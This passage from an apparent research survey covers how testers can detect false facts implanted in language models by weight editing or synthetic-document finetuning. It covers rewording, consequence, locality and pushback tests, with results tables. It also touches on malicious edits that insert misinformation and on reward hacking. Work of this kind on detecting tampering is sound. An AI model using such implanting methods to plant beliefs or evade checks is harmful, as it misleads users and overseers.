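The unedited models got some of these questions right, even though they had failed the original question every time. Most edits did little to improve on that. GRACE, which had the highest efficacy overall, did worse than the unedited model on all five types of question, and two kinds of fine-tuning did worse on some types. The only method that clearly helped was putting the correct fact in the prompt.

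GRACE keeps a table of edits beside one layer of the model and swaps in a stored value when an input resembles one in the table. A reworded question that matches no entry should get the unedited model's answer, so failed matches can't explain a score below the unedited model's. Perhaps GRACE sometimes matches a yes-or-no question to an edit and supplies a name where the answer should be "yes", but the researchers didn't test this.

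HalluEditBench shows that rewording a question can stop a model from giving an implanted fact even when the fact is true, so the weakness in the earlier experiments can't come only from the implants being false. A model's natural errors also come and go with the wording, so an answer that changes between two phrasings is weak evidence of tampering.

### Superficial editing

A much shorter piece of text can bring back the old answer if it is about the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit *superficial* when the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one after a suitable prefix. If f′ is the edited model, x the prompt and a the prefix, then

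f′(x) = o* but f′(a + x) = o

OM is the share of prefixed prompts to which the model replies with the old answer. OP is the share for which the old answer is more probable than the new one, whatever the model replies. Unlike with efficacy, a high score on either measure means a weak edit.

Suppose an edit makes a model name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The prefix is a summary of Biden's Wikipedia article (at most three sentences), Biden's name repeated several times, or the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table gives OM for Llama 3 8B on facts drawn from CounterFact.

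| Prefix | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the old answer | 73% | 53% | 55% | 35% |
| Old answer repeated | 68% | 40% | 62% | 34% |
| Question containing the old answer | 35% | 37% | 38% | 34% |

AlphaEdit scored 100% on efficacy and 84% on generalization for the facts in the top row, yet its model gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases after the Wikipedia summary. The usual benchmark scores barely predicted this. The ranking of methods isn't stable either. On Qwen2.5 14B, the model edited with MEMIT gave the old answer in 74% of cases after the same kind of summary, slightly more than the 73% for AlphaEdit.

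None of these percentages estimates how often edits revert in general, because Xie and colleagues chose facts known to revert. They began with facts that the unedited model recalled exactly, edited them with ROME, and kept only those for which a prefix brought back the old answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results. The 72.5% therefore means that facts that had reverted under at least one of those three editors usually reverted under AlphaEdit too.

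### How much of the reversion is just copying

In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested a set of facts that they had not selected for reversion. They put one sentence of at most 20 words before each prompt. If an edit had turned Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, they might add that "he" started playing basketball in high school. They counted a reply, up to 50 tokens long, as correct only if it contained the new answer and never mentioned the old one.

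They also ran the same prompts on the unedited Llama 3 8B, which is closer to a control than anything in the other experiments. The table compares the unedited model with the same model after 1,000 MEMIT edits.

| Sentence in front mentions | Edited model gives the new answer | Unedited model gives that same (false) answer |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 90.9% | 1.3% |
| The subject | 86.4% | 1.1% |
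| The old, true answer | 46.4% | 0.4% |
| Something related to the old answer | 72.7% | 0.9% |
| The new, false answer | 93.6% | 40.1% |
| Something related to the new answer | 88.0% | 13.0% |

Most of the edit's apparent fragility may come from a general tendency to repeat whatever the context has just mentioned. Naming the old answer lowered the edit's score by 44.5 percentage points, but naming the false answer to an unedited model made it 38.8 points more likely to give that answer. Mistral 7B shows nearly the same pattern: the edit lost 36.0 points, and the false answer gained 31.6 in the unedited model.

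The comparison isn't exact, because the unedited model probably didn't know all of these facts, and a model with no firm answer is easier to lead. Still, the comparison makes the prefixes for superficial editing hard to interpret on their own, since the summary, the repetition and the question can all give the model the old answer. A fair test would put a summary about a false answer before the genuine facts, but Xie and colleagues don't report one.

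Where the sentence appears also matters. Park and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the sentence in the user's message instead of in the text the model was continuing, using a more lenient score based on only the first 10 tokens. MEMIT's success dropped from 86.5% to 73.9% with a sentence related to the old answer, and from 92.4% to 87.4% with a random sentence. A tester should therefore put the passage in the same place for every fact, and include an irrelevant passage to measure the effect of adding any passage at all.

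The superficial-editing prefixes also require the old answer, which someone testing a suspect model may not know. The tester can find it in any cookbook for the cake claim, but may have to test a claim about a minor footballer with passages about the subject instead, since these don't require guessing what the implanted fact replaced.

### Facts from documents, and genuine facts

Slocum and colleagues tested the facts they implanted with synthetic documents (SDF) by changing the setting more drastically, rather than by using blanks, pronouns or related passages. They asked open-ended questions and set practical tasks, such as making a web page with a sample recipe, in which the model would have to use the fact without anyone asking for it. The models trained on documents mostly used the implanted version in these tasks, except for egregious facts, while models edited with AlphaEdit seldom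 did. Giving AlphaEdit many differently worded edits for each claim did not consistently improve the results.

The researchers kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of the same description of the false world. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the fact elsewhere. A tester who only rephrases the question would probably miss the difference between the two kinds of model.

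Text in front of the question can also make a model more likely to recall an implanted fact. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) looked at facts that editing methods had trained into models from running text. The models recalled a fact less well the later it came in that text, and putting the original preceding text back in front of the question restored the recall. The explanation is that the model had learned to predict the fact from the text before it, which an ordinary question leaves out. SDF uses the same training objective but spreads each fact over thousands of different documents, which should make recall less dependent on any one lead-in. A tester could check this guess by comparing recall after a passage that reads like a synthetic document with recall after one on the same subject that doesn't.

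Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of Llama 2 7B on the new answers, which is a long way from SDF but closer to it than ROME is. When the test used a passage and a pronoun, the model still gave the new answer 85.7% of the time, more than twice as often as with MEMIT. On plain paraphrases it did so only 70.5% of the time. It would be odd for a fact to hold up better under the harder test. The fine-tuned model may have started to give the new answer whenever the subject came up, and questions about other facts would show whether it had.

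None of these experiments took facts that a model had learned in pretraining, confirmed that it could state them, and tested them with the same blanks, pronouns and passages as the implanted facts. The little evidence available suggests that a model would also recall genuine facts less often in these tests. The unedited Llama 2 7B completed 57% of the CounterFact prompts with the true answer when given the worked examples, but only 31.8% without them, a difference of 25 points from the format alone.

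The 39.6% for MEMIT has no baseline until someone runs the comparison. A tester can run it for one model with the matched set from the previous section. The tester would keep only the facts that the model states on the direct prompt, then count how many of each kind it still states under each rewording.

It is best to test the genuine facts on an unedited copy of the model as well. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found that a long series of edits changes how much a model relies on its own memory versus a document in the prompt, even for facts that nobody edited. The edits may therefore make a heavily edited model accept passages that contradict the genuine facts, and the implanted facts would then look more robust by comparison than they are.

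## Asking for consequences and checking unrelated facts

A model implanted with the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F should answer that a pan rated for 400°F is unsafe for baking them. If the tester asks about the pan without mentioning the baking temperature, the model has to use the implanted fact instead of repeating it. The tester can also ask about facts that should have stayed the same, such as the temperature for roasting a chicken, because a careless implant often makes the model wrong about related facts too.

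### One edit and six kinds of question

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *ripple effects* for the changes that follow logically from an edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, checks these changes with six kinds of question. One example gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Answer wanted |
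|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation holds both ways |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
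| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Subject aliasing is a form of rewording. Logical generalization and the two kinds of compositionality test the consequences of a fact, while preservation and relation specificity test for damage to other facts.

The compositionality questions are *multi-hop*, meaning their answers require combining two or more facts. MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in the same year, tests only multi-hop questions. Suppose an edit replaces Ilya Sutskever with Jakub Pachocki as chief scientist of OpenAI, an example from Huang and colleagues. The tester asks where OpenAI's chief scientist was born. To answer correctly, the model has to combine the edited fact that Pachocki holds the job with the fact, already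 stored in the model, that he was born in Poland. In triple notation, the edit changes (s, r, o) to (s, r, o\*), and the question asks for z\* in (o\*, r′, z\*). A model that doesn't use the edit will go through Sutskever (o) instead and answer "Russia".

It isn't always clear what follows from an edit. Cohen and colleagues treat Prince's mother as a fact that should stay the same, yet one of their rules for writing questions is that siblings share a mother, which would give Prince the mother of Nicholas Carminowe. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, describe the same difficulty with fathers: if an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, Alice could acquire Carol's father or Carol could acquire Alice's, and the edit doesn't determine which. A tester should therefore ask only about consequences with one right answer. Synthetic documents have less of this problem, because their writers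 can specify the consequences when they describe the false world, such as whether a year is still the same length under an inverse cube law of gravity.

Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and they dropped any question that relied on facts the model hadn't known before the edit. Even so, editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% across the models tested, which ranged from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Scores on questions using aliases were at least 87% in every setting, but scores on logical generalization were often poor, especially for famous subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 54% on logical generalization for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. A prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact did better overall than any of the editing methods, beating ROME by 29 points on the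 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

These models are now very old, but the types of error they made are still useful to a tester. For each of three models edited with ROME, the researchers sorted 200 failures by hand:

| Model edited with ROME | Gave the old answer | Declined to answer | Gave another wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
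| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

In most failures, the model gave something other than the old answer. Replies such as "a mystery" were common, which suggests that the edit disturbed information stored in the model without replacing it. As with reworded questions, the tester needs to count such replies separately from returns to the old answer.

### Newer editors, and editors that plan ahead

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) ran the benchmark on 100 edits to facts about popular subjects, made one at a time. SUIT is also the name of their editing method, which resembles AlphaEdit but tries to remove from the key any features the subject shares with many others.

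| Criterion | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21% | 19% | 26% |
| Compositionality I | 48% | 26% | 50% |
| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Preservation | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 60% | 22% | 50% |

The zeros are consistent with an edit that depends on the subject's name, since the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince. However, 100 edits is a small sample, and scores for the same method vary a lot between studies. MEMIT scored 13% on aliases here, but Dong and colleagues measured 76% on Llama 3 8B, also with popular subjects.

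Logical generalization is more consistently poor. Dong and colleagues tested four methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, on Llama 3 8B and a small Qwen model, and scores ranged from 17% to 24%. The larger model did no better than the smaller one.

ChainEdit uses logical rules to work out the consequences of an edit, rather than relying on the model to infer them. It takes rules from Wikidata, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father", and keeps those that the language model judges to be generally true. It then uses them to find which other facts the edit should change, and edits those too. This raised MEMIT's logical generalization on Llama 3 8B from 19% to 59%.

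*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that plans the changes to a fact and its neighbours together, and refuses an edit when the plan looks unlikely to work. On 839 edits to popular subjects in Llama 3 8B, it scored 72% on logical generalization and 58% on multi-hop questions. AlphaEdit scored 61% on logical generalization in the same study. That is nearly three times its score in Park, Kim and Jo's test, but the two scores aren't comparable, because Huang, Liu and colleagues also gave every method neighbouring facts to edit, of the kind the benchmark asks about.

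Consequence questions provide much weaker evidence when the implanter has thought of the same consequences. An editing program can automatically list the consequences of a changed family relation or birthplace because they follow standard rules. It's harder to anticipate every practical task in which an oven temperature might matter, so a tester should include some consequences that take several steps to reach and don't appear in any database.

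HalluEditBench, the benchmark of corrected errors from the previous section, shows that models also have trouble using true implanted facts to answer related questions. Huang and colleagues asked questions of two to six hops about each corrected fact. Accuracy fell sharply from one hop to two for every editing method, and most of the edited models did worse than the unedited model. The only method that helped was putting the correct fact in the prompt, and it helped only slightly.

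### Consequences of facts learned from documents

Slocum and colleagues gave their models consequence tests that were much less like database queries. For each of their 24 false facts, they used three kinds of task:

- **Downstream tasks** ask for a piece of work that involves the fact, such as code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications** ask about something the fact would directly affect. For the cake claim, one question concerns temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries.
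- **Fermi estimates** ask for a rough calculation of a quantity several steps away from the fact. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Facts from synthetic documents affected replies about causal implications, Fermi estimates and downstream tasks, while facts edited in with AlphaEdit again did not. Models that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity changed their estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Facts in a well-written system prompt affected replies about as widely as those from documents.

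A tester who asked only about consequences would therefore probably mistake many facts implanted through documents for genuine knowledge. Prompted models also applied their facts to related tasks, yet readily gave them up when challenged, so a fact's spread to related tasks doesn't mean the model will keep it under pressure.

When scoring, the researchers skipped replies that didn't clearly fit either version of the fact. This is reasonable for finding out which version a model uses, but it leaves out failures to use either one, such as a recipe with no oven temperature. If these failures are more common with implanted facts than with genuine ones, the published scores won't show it. A tester should report the share of unclear replies alongside the share that fit the implanted fact.

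The unmodified model provides some control, because its replies show how often a reply would count as fitting the false fact without any implant. As with direct questions, this happened often for events after the knowledge cutoff.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* repeats the three kinds of task with 25 false facts and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which could reason at length before answering. One false fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The tasks include planning a trip to Canada's capital and estimating its elevation. SDF facts again affected the replies. When the original model went along with a fact written into its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from, in its answer or reasoning. The hybrid method, which trains a model to accept facts from its prompt, made such mentions less common.

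### Evidence that documents do not always change behaviour

Other experiments with synthetic documents found much less spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) used documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on them shifted the sentiment of a model's replies to questions directly about those subjects, but it didn't affect replies to loosely related questions or behaviour in downstream tasks. The study also fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. That training did affect results on a downstream task that measured gender bias, though its effect on answers weakened as the questions became less related to the training material.

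This only partly contradicts Slocum and colleagues. Code for an oven needs a temperature, and the code is wrong if the temperature is wrong. But a model could accept all the information about factory farming and still plan the same menu. Consequence questions work best when the fact settles the answer. When the fact only makes one answer more attractive, a model's failure to act on it is weak evidence that the model doesn't believe it.

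Training on many documents doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training on about 56,000 documents, or roughly 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Wang and colleagues usually used for a fact. The documents describe a world where people have come to see reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as helpful for making AI safe. The training was meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to reward hack starts behaving badly in other ways, but it did not. Again, the implanted material concerned how to regard a practice, so this is weaker evidence about facts like the cake claim.

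The cake claim spread unevenly in a small experiment with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion weights. A classifier read the models' activations and gave each statement a probability of being true. After SDF, the probability for the implanted claim rose by 0.53 in the smaller model and 0.38 in the larger one. For 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, the average probability rose by 0.27 in the smaller model but fell by 0.02 in the larger one. A different false fact, that the results of sums depend on where you are, did spread in the larger model. The experiment tested activations rather than answers and used few statements per fact, but it suggests that testers can't assume every SDF fact will spread, even though most did in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

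### Genuine facts can fail the same questions

A model that knows a genuine fact may still fail to use it, for at least two reasons. It may not know the other fact the question requires, or it may know both but fail to combine them.

Even before a fact is implanted, a model often lacks other facts that the test questions rely on. When Cohen and colleagues removed the questions affected by these gaps, 87% of LLaMA's questions about popular subjects remained, but only 49% of those about random subjects and 44% of those about recent facts. A tester who skipped this step would wrongly blame the implant for many of the gaps.

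Dong and colleagues checked how much of the problem comes from missing knowledge. They ran RippleEdits on Llama 3 8B, edited with a variant of MEMIT, in three ways: with the original questions, with only the questions whose connecting facts the model already knew, and with the connecting facts written into the prompt.

| Questions | Logical generalization | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 19.3% | 33.2% |
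| Only those whose connecting facts the model knew | 19.5% | 34.6% |
| Connecting facts written into the prompt | 33.1% | 68.4% |

Knowing the connecting facts made almost no difference, but having them in the prompt eliminated more than half of the multi-hop failures. Part of this gain may come from copying. If the prompt states that Pachocki was born in Poland, "Poland" is the obvious answer to a question about a birthplace, whether or not the model has connected Pachocki to OpenAI. The results show that a model can hold an edited fact and a connecting fact without combining them, but they don't show how often it would fail to combine two facts from pretraining.

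Correct answers can mislead too, because a model can reach them without knowing the fact that the question is supposed to test. In HalluEditBench, the unedited models answered some multi-hop questions correctly despite getting the underlying single fact wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the answers to the multi-hop questions. The models may also have guessed correctly, since two people who might hold the same post often come from the same country.

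Memorized answers can help expose an edit, however. Dong and colleagues describe a model edited to name Donald Trump as president of the United States that still names Jill Biden as first lady. The first lady's name appeared often in the pretraining text, so the model could memorize it without inferring it from the president's, and changing the president doesn't change that memory. Such questions are likely to bring out the old answer after a bare edit. But they are poor controls for genuine knowledge, because a model can answer them without combining facts.

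A fair comparison therefore uses the same kind of question for both groups of facts. Let

c = share of consequence questions answered correctly, among those for which the model gets each required fact right when asked separately

and calculate c for implanted facts and for matched genuine ones. "Correctly" here means in line with the fact the model states, even if that fact is false. If c is 30% for the implants and 50% for the genuine facts, only the difference of 20 points counts as a sign of implantation.

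The tester can avoid both memorized answers and missing knowledge by supplying the second fact in the question in a way that doesn't reveal the answer:

| Fact | Consequence question | Answer that uses the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted: cakes bake at 450°F | "My pan is rated up to 400°F. Can I bake a cake in it the usual way?" | No (with 350°F it would be yes) |
| Genuine: chicken is safe at 165°F | "My meat thermometer only goes up to 150°F. Can it tell me when the chicken is safe?" | No |

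Each question requires one comparison, and neither exact wording is likely to be common in training text. The tester should add versions where the answer is "yes", because a cautious model may say "no" to any question about kitchen safety.

The length limit on answers also matters. Cohen and colleagues let models generate at most 20 tokens, so the models couldn't write out the steps. With more space, a model might first write "cakes usually bake at 450°F" and then compare that with the pan's rating, which turns a consequence question into a direct one. This could help an edited model use its implant or help it detect that something is wrong. Asking every question with both a short and a long limit, and using the same limits for implanted and genuine facts, would show which effect is larger.

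### How to score facts that should not have changed

*Locality* is the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. It gives testers a second signal, because a model may answer every question about an implanted fact's consequences correctly even though the edit damaged the facts around it. Deciding what counts as damage is difficult, and the choice of score can change the result completely.

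Many benchmarks use questions about other subjects that share the old answer. If an edit replaces Google with Apple as the developer of Chrome, these questions might ask who developed Android. With a for the old answer, a\* for the new one and x′ for such a neighbouring prompt,

locality = share of neighbouring prompts for which P(a | x′) > P(a\* | x′)

This score is as lenient as the usual one for paraphrases, since a model can pass even if it answers "Microsoft". Park, Kim and Jo also used a stricter score, which requires the model to produce the old answer. They tested only facts that the unedited model had got right, so its score is 100% by construction. The table gives both scores for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits.

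| Editor | Old answer more probable than the new one | Model actually gives the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 71.1% | 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7% | 31.0% |
| SUIT | 84.4% | 74.2% |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit seem to leave most neighbouring facts intact on the lenient score, but they lose more than two thirds of them on the strict one. SUIT's much better result shows that locality is a limited signal, because a more precise editing method leaves less damage to find.

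The unedited model's own replies are sometimes a better reference than a list of correct answers. The prompts in zsRE are ordinary questions, and the unedited Llama 3 8B seldom reproduced the recorded answers word for word. Asked which airport China United Airlines belongs to, for example, it might give a full sentence naming a different airport from the one in the dataset. If Park, Kim and Jo had required the recorded answers, only 144 of 19,086 items would have remained. They therefore saved the unedited model's replies and checked whether the edited model's replies began the same way. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the first token matched in 31% of cases and the first four in 18%. This comparison includes errors the model has always made, and changes to those are as much a sign of tampering as changes to correct answers, but it also counts harmless changes of wording as damage.

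It is hard to tell how much of the change is harmless. HalluEditBench measures how often a model's reply stays the same after an edit when the question is about the same subject but a different relation, such as who is CEO of OpenAI after an edit to its chief scientist. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, five of the seven editing methods kept fewer than 40% of replies unchanged. In-context editing changes no weights, but it still kept only about 60% on Llama 3 8B, so adding a sentence about a different fact to the prompt was enough to change about 40% of replies. A tester should first measure this instability in the unedited model by adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt and counting how many answers change.

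Editing a fact seems to disturb the facts closest to it most. Huang, Liu and colleagues measured how often five editors disturbed facts in GPT-J that should have stayed the same, and the average was 65%. The damage was greater when the edited fact's key was closer to the keys of the facts to be preserved. They describe this as a correlation, but it gives a tester a reason to check facts near the suspect one first.

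### Telling real things from invented ones

Training on documents can cause damage that ordinary locality questions miss. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a test by Nutter and colleagues (2026) of whether a model can still tell what is real. The tester asks "Is e real or fictional? It is", where e is the name of a person, place or thing, and reads off the probability p(e) that the model continues with "real". The score is

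reality separation = mean p(e) for 24 real entities − mean p(e) for 24 fictional ones

averaged over three wordings and three system prompts. A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't tell the difference scores 0. The fictional entities are either famous, such as Hogwarts, or newly invented, such as a mineral called "orrenite".

Models that had each learned one false fact through SDF lost this ability, while the model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of it. No model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by more than noise, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss. The SDF models had trained on about 10,000 documents that treat a falsehood as fact, often with invented names and details to support it. Perhaps they learned to treat unfamiliar names in general as real. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data,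 as Slocum and colleagues do, might reduce the effect. A tester could check this by training one model with those pages and one without.

The score doesn't identify the implanted fact, and ordinary training might lower it too. In the small experiment with Llama 3 models, SDF reduced the 8B model's average gap between the probabilities it assigned to true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, while training on customer-service dialogues about flights left it unchanged. A low score may mean that the model learned a false fact from documents or that its developer fine-tuned it on something unusual.

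All these measures are easiest to interpret with an unedited copy of the model. An outside tester often has only the suspect model, and so can't tell whether editing caused an error or the model always made it. The best available substitute is to compare the model's answers in different areas. For the cake claim, the tester would ask for the usual temperatures for muffins, biscuits, bread and roast vegetables, then ask similar questions about facts near a genuine control, such as safe temperatures for pork, fish and eggs. More errors around the cake claim than around the control would be mildly suspicious. If the model also gave 450°F for muffins and biscuits, that would be much stronger evidence, because ordinary errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

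## Disputing the answer: doubt, pushback and debate

In the central part of the test, unlike in the earlier questions, the tester tells the model that its answer might be wrong. After the model says that cakes bake at 450°F, the tester disputes this and sees whether the model keeps to 450°F, goes back to 350°F or does something else.

### Six protocols and how to score them

The table lists the main protocols, roughly from mildest to most forceful.

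| Protocol | What the tester does about the cake claim | How researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed doubt | Replies that 450°F can't be right and asks the model to think again | Ma and colleagues searched the reply for the new answer and the old one |
| Repeated contradiction | Says that the answer is wrong, for up to ten turns | Huang and colleagues counted the "yes" replies in each turn, where "yes" meant standing by the fact |
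| Warning in the system prompt | Tells the model that its training included something false, then asks for the temperature | Slocum and colleagues had a judge model decide which version of the world the reply fitted |
| Request to find the error | Shows a text recommending 450°F, asks what is false in it, then asks for the temperature again | Same judge |
| Debate | Has a second model argue against 450°F for four turns | Same judge |
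| Longer reasoning | Tells the model to question what it knows and think for longer before answering | Same judge |

These scores aren't interchangeable. Slocum and colleagues discarded any reply that didn't clearly fit the true or the false version, as they did with consequence questions. Suppose 100 debates about cakes end with 40 clear answers of 450°F, 20 of 350°F and 40 evasive replies. Discarding the evasive replies gives a score of 67%, but the hold rate is 40%, because the model still asserted 450°F in only 40 of the 100 debates.

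Models tend to become evasive in long arguments. One of the false facts is that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022; they actually rejected the amendment. In a debate that Slocum and colleagues published, a model with this claim in its system prompt eventually conceded that its account was "problematic", but never said that the amendment had failed. Such a reply counts as dropping the false fact but not as reverting to the true one.

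*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* keeps every attempt in the count, which avoids that problem but creates another. In its pushback test, the user asks whether the claim is accurate, objects that reliable sources contradict the answer, and finally says that authoritative references state the opposite and the model should correct itself. An attempt counts as held only if the model asserts the claim at the start and still asserts it at the end, so the score is a product:

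score = P(asserts it at first) × P(still asserts it | asserted it at first)

A model can score 40% by asserting the claim in 80% of attempts and abandoning it in half of those when challenged, or by asserting it in only 40% of attempts and never abandoning it. A tester should report both how often the model asserts the claim and how often it keeps the claim when challenged, since only the second rate measures its response to the challenge.

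HalluEditBench counts "yes" replies, but a model that tends to agree may say "yes" to anything. Testers can guard against this by wording half the questions so that "no" is the answer consistent with the fact.

### What doubt did to edited facts

Ma and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, the model from their rewording tests, by expressing doubt about 2,000 edited CounterFact facts. The table adds two methods to those described earlier. KN (Knowledge Neurons) tries to change a fact by altering individual neurons. The fine-tuning row covers 1,000 facts and uses the one-layer method that did well with passages and pronouns. All figures are percentages.

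| Method | New answer to the direct prompt | New answer after doubt | Old answer after doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 24.2 | 33.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 16.9 | 40.7 |
| MEND | 55.6 | 9.8 | 30.6 |
| SERAC | 100.0 | 9.0 | 40.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 7.1 | 42.7 |
| In-context | 99.7 | 1.3 | 49.3 |
| KN | 2.3 | 0.8 | 49.1 |

Whether doubt does more damage than rewording depends on the method, so passing one part of the test is evidently weak evidence of passing another. The in-context method stayed above 74% through every combination of context and question but fell to 1.3% under doubt. Fine-tuning beat MEMIT on questions with a passage and a pronoun but did much worse than MEMIT under doubt. ROME scored only slightly lower under doubt (16.9%) than on those questions (21.3%), while SERAC scored even lower on fill-in-the-blank sentences (1.4%) than under doubt (9.0%).

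The wording of the researchers' challenges explains some of this. They used two messages. In the first, the user objects that the answer contradicts their understanding, says the right answer is clearly something else, and asks the model to rethink. In the second, the user states the old answer and asks "Am I right?", and the researchers then write the start of the model's reply, in which it agrees with the user and apologises for the confusion. The model only has to fill in the answer after that apology, and in that position it would give up most facts, implanted or not.

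The KN row is an accidental control, because KN hardly ever implanted the new answer and so left the model close to unedited. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, found much the same with Llama 3 8B, where KN left the share of target answers at about 21% and its locality score was 96%. After doubt, the KN model in Ma and colleagues' test gave the old answer 49.1% of the time, more often than the models edited with ROME or MEMIT, even though it had no working edit to revert. This is probably because one of the two messages contains the old answer. If the messages count equally, a model that copied the old answer whenever it appeared, and never gave it otherwise, would score 50%. Much of the apparent reversion in the last column could therefore be copying.

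The hold rates are harder to dismiss, but they are less exact than they look. If the scripted apology made the model give way every time, MEMIT's overall rate of 24.2% would correspond to 48.4% under the plain objection. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B kept only 40% of its correct trivia answers when the user merely said they were wrong, so MEMIT's facts might be no weaker than ordinary knowledge in a small model. By the same calculation, the in-context method's hold rate under the plain objection would be at most 2.6%, far below any plausible baseline for genuine facts in a model of this kind.

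The results also depend heavily on the model and the questions:

| Test | MEMIT: held after doubt | ROME: held after doubt | In-context: held after doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 24.2% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, CounterFact | 58.7% | 44.8% | – |
| Llama 2 7B, zsRE | 47.3% | 40.1% | 7.4% |
| GPT-J, real changes in the world | 42.7% | 46.3% | 2.1% |

MEMIT's hold rate was 34.5 points higher in the model with 13 billion weights than in the one with 7 billion, while MEMIT and ROME differed by only 7.3 points in the smaller model. HalluEditBench, which tested edits over ten turns of contradiction, also found that the base model mattered a great deal, as did the editing method. In-context edits again held worse than those made by the other methods.

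The edits in the last row of the table were true. They updated GPT-J, a model from 2021, with facts that changed between April 2021 and April 2023. More than half of them still failed, so being true evidently doesn't protect an edit when the model had learned something else before.

An edit can remain in a model that gives way when challenged. Ma and colleagues added a step in which GLM-4, the stronger model from their rewording tests, worked out what knowledge the doubtful message was asking for before the edited model answered. With ROME, this raised the share of new answers after doubt from 16.9% to 51.3%, and another version of the step raised it to 75.5%. The new answer was still in the weights, but the doubtful wording had kept the model from giving it. A tester who sees 450°F disappear after an objection should therefore ask again in a new conversation. If 450°F comes back, the objection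 changed the reply but not the model's default answer, which can equally happen with a genuine fact.

An edit can also fail when nobody objects to it. In the 50 chats where GPT-4 played a curious user, 38% of the edits reverted. Obvious inventions, such as a border between the United Kingdom and China, appeared in 78% of the chats, and in 16% the model called a real person or thing fictional. A cluster of inventions about one subject might be a more useful warning sign than reversion. Testing this would require holding the same chats with the unedited Llama 2 7B, because it also invents things.

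None of these edits came from an attacker. EditRisk-Bench, published in May 2026, tests edits that insert misinformation, bias or unsafe advice, and ROME made Llama 3 8B give the attacker's answer 99.1% of the time. Mao and colleagues score single-fact edits on success, consequences and locality, without disputing the model's answer. ROME performs the same calculation whether the new fact is malicious or harmless, so there is no obvious reason for malicious edits to withstand a challenge better, but these scores don't test whether they do.

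### Documents make firmer facts

Slocum and colleagues tested their 24 false facts with the warning, the search for an error and the debate, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Most facts from synthetic documents survived all three, though the egregious ones were less robust. Facts in a system prompt failed much more often. AlphaEdit's facts also failed, but many had not been properly implanted before the challenges, so challenging them reveals less.

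In a warning that began "You were just finetuned on something false", the researchers asked the model to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly. In the Kansas example, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both answered that voters had defeated it. The researchers also tried less explicit warnings, which only asked for scrutiny or added that some of the model's recent replies had supported a false belief. More explicit warnings lowered scores further, but the extra drop was small for SDF models. It made little difference whether the warning was in the system prompt or the user's message.

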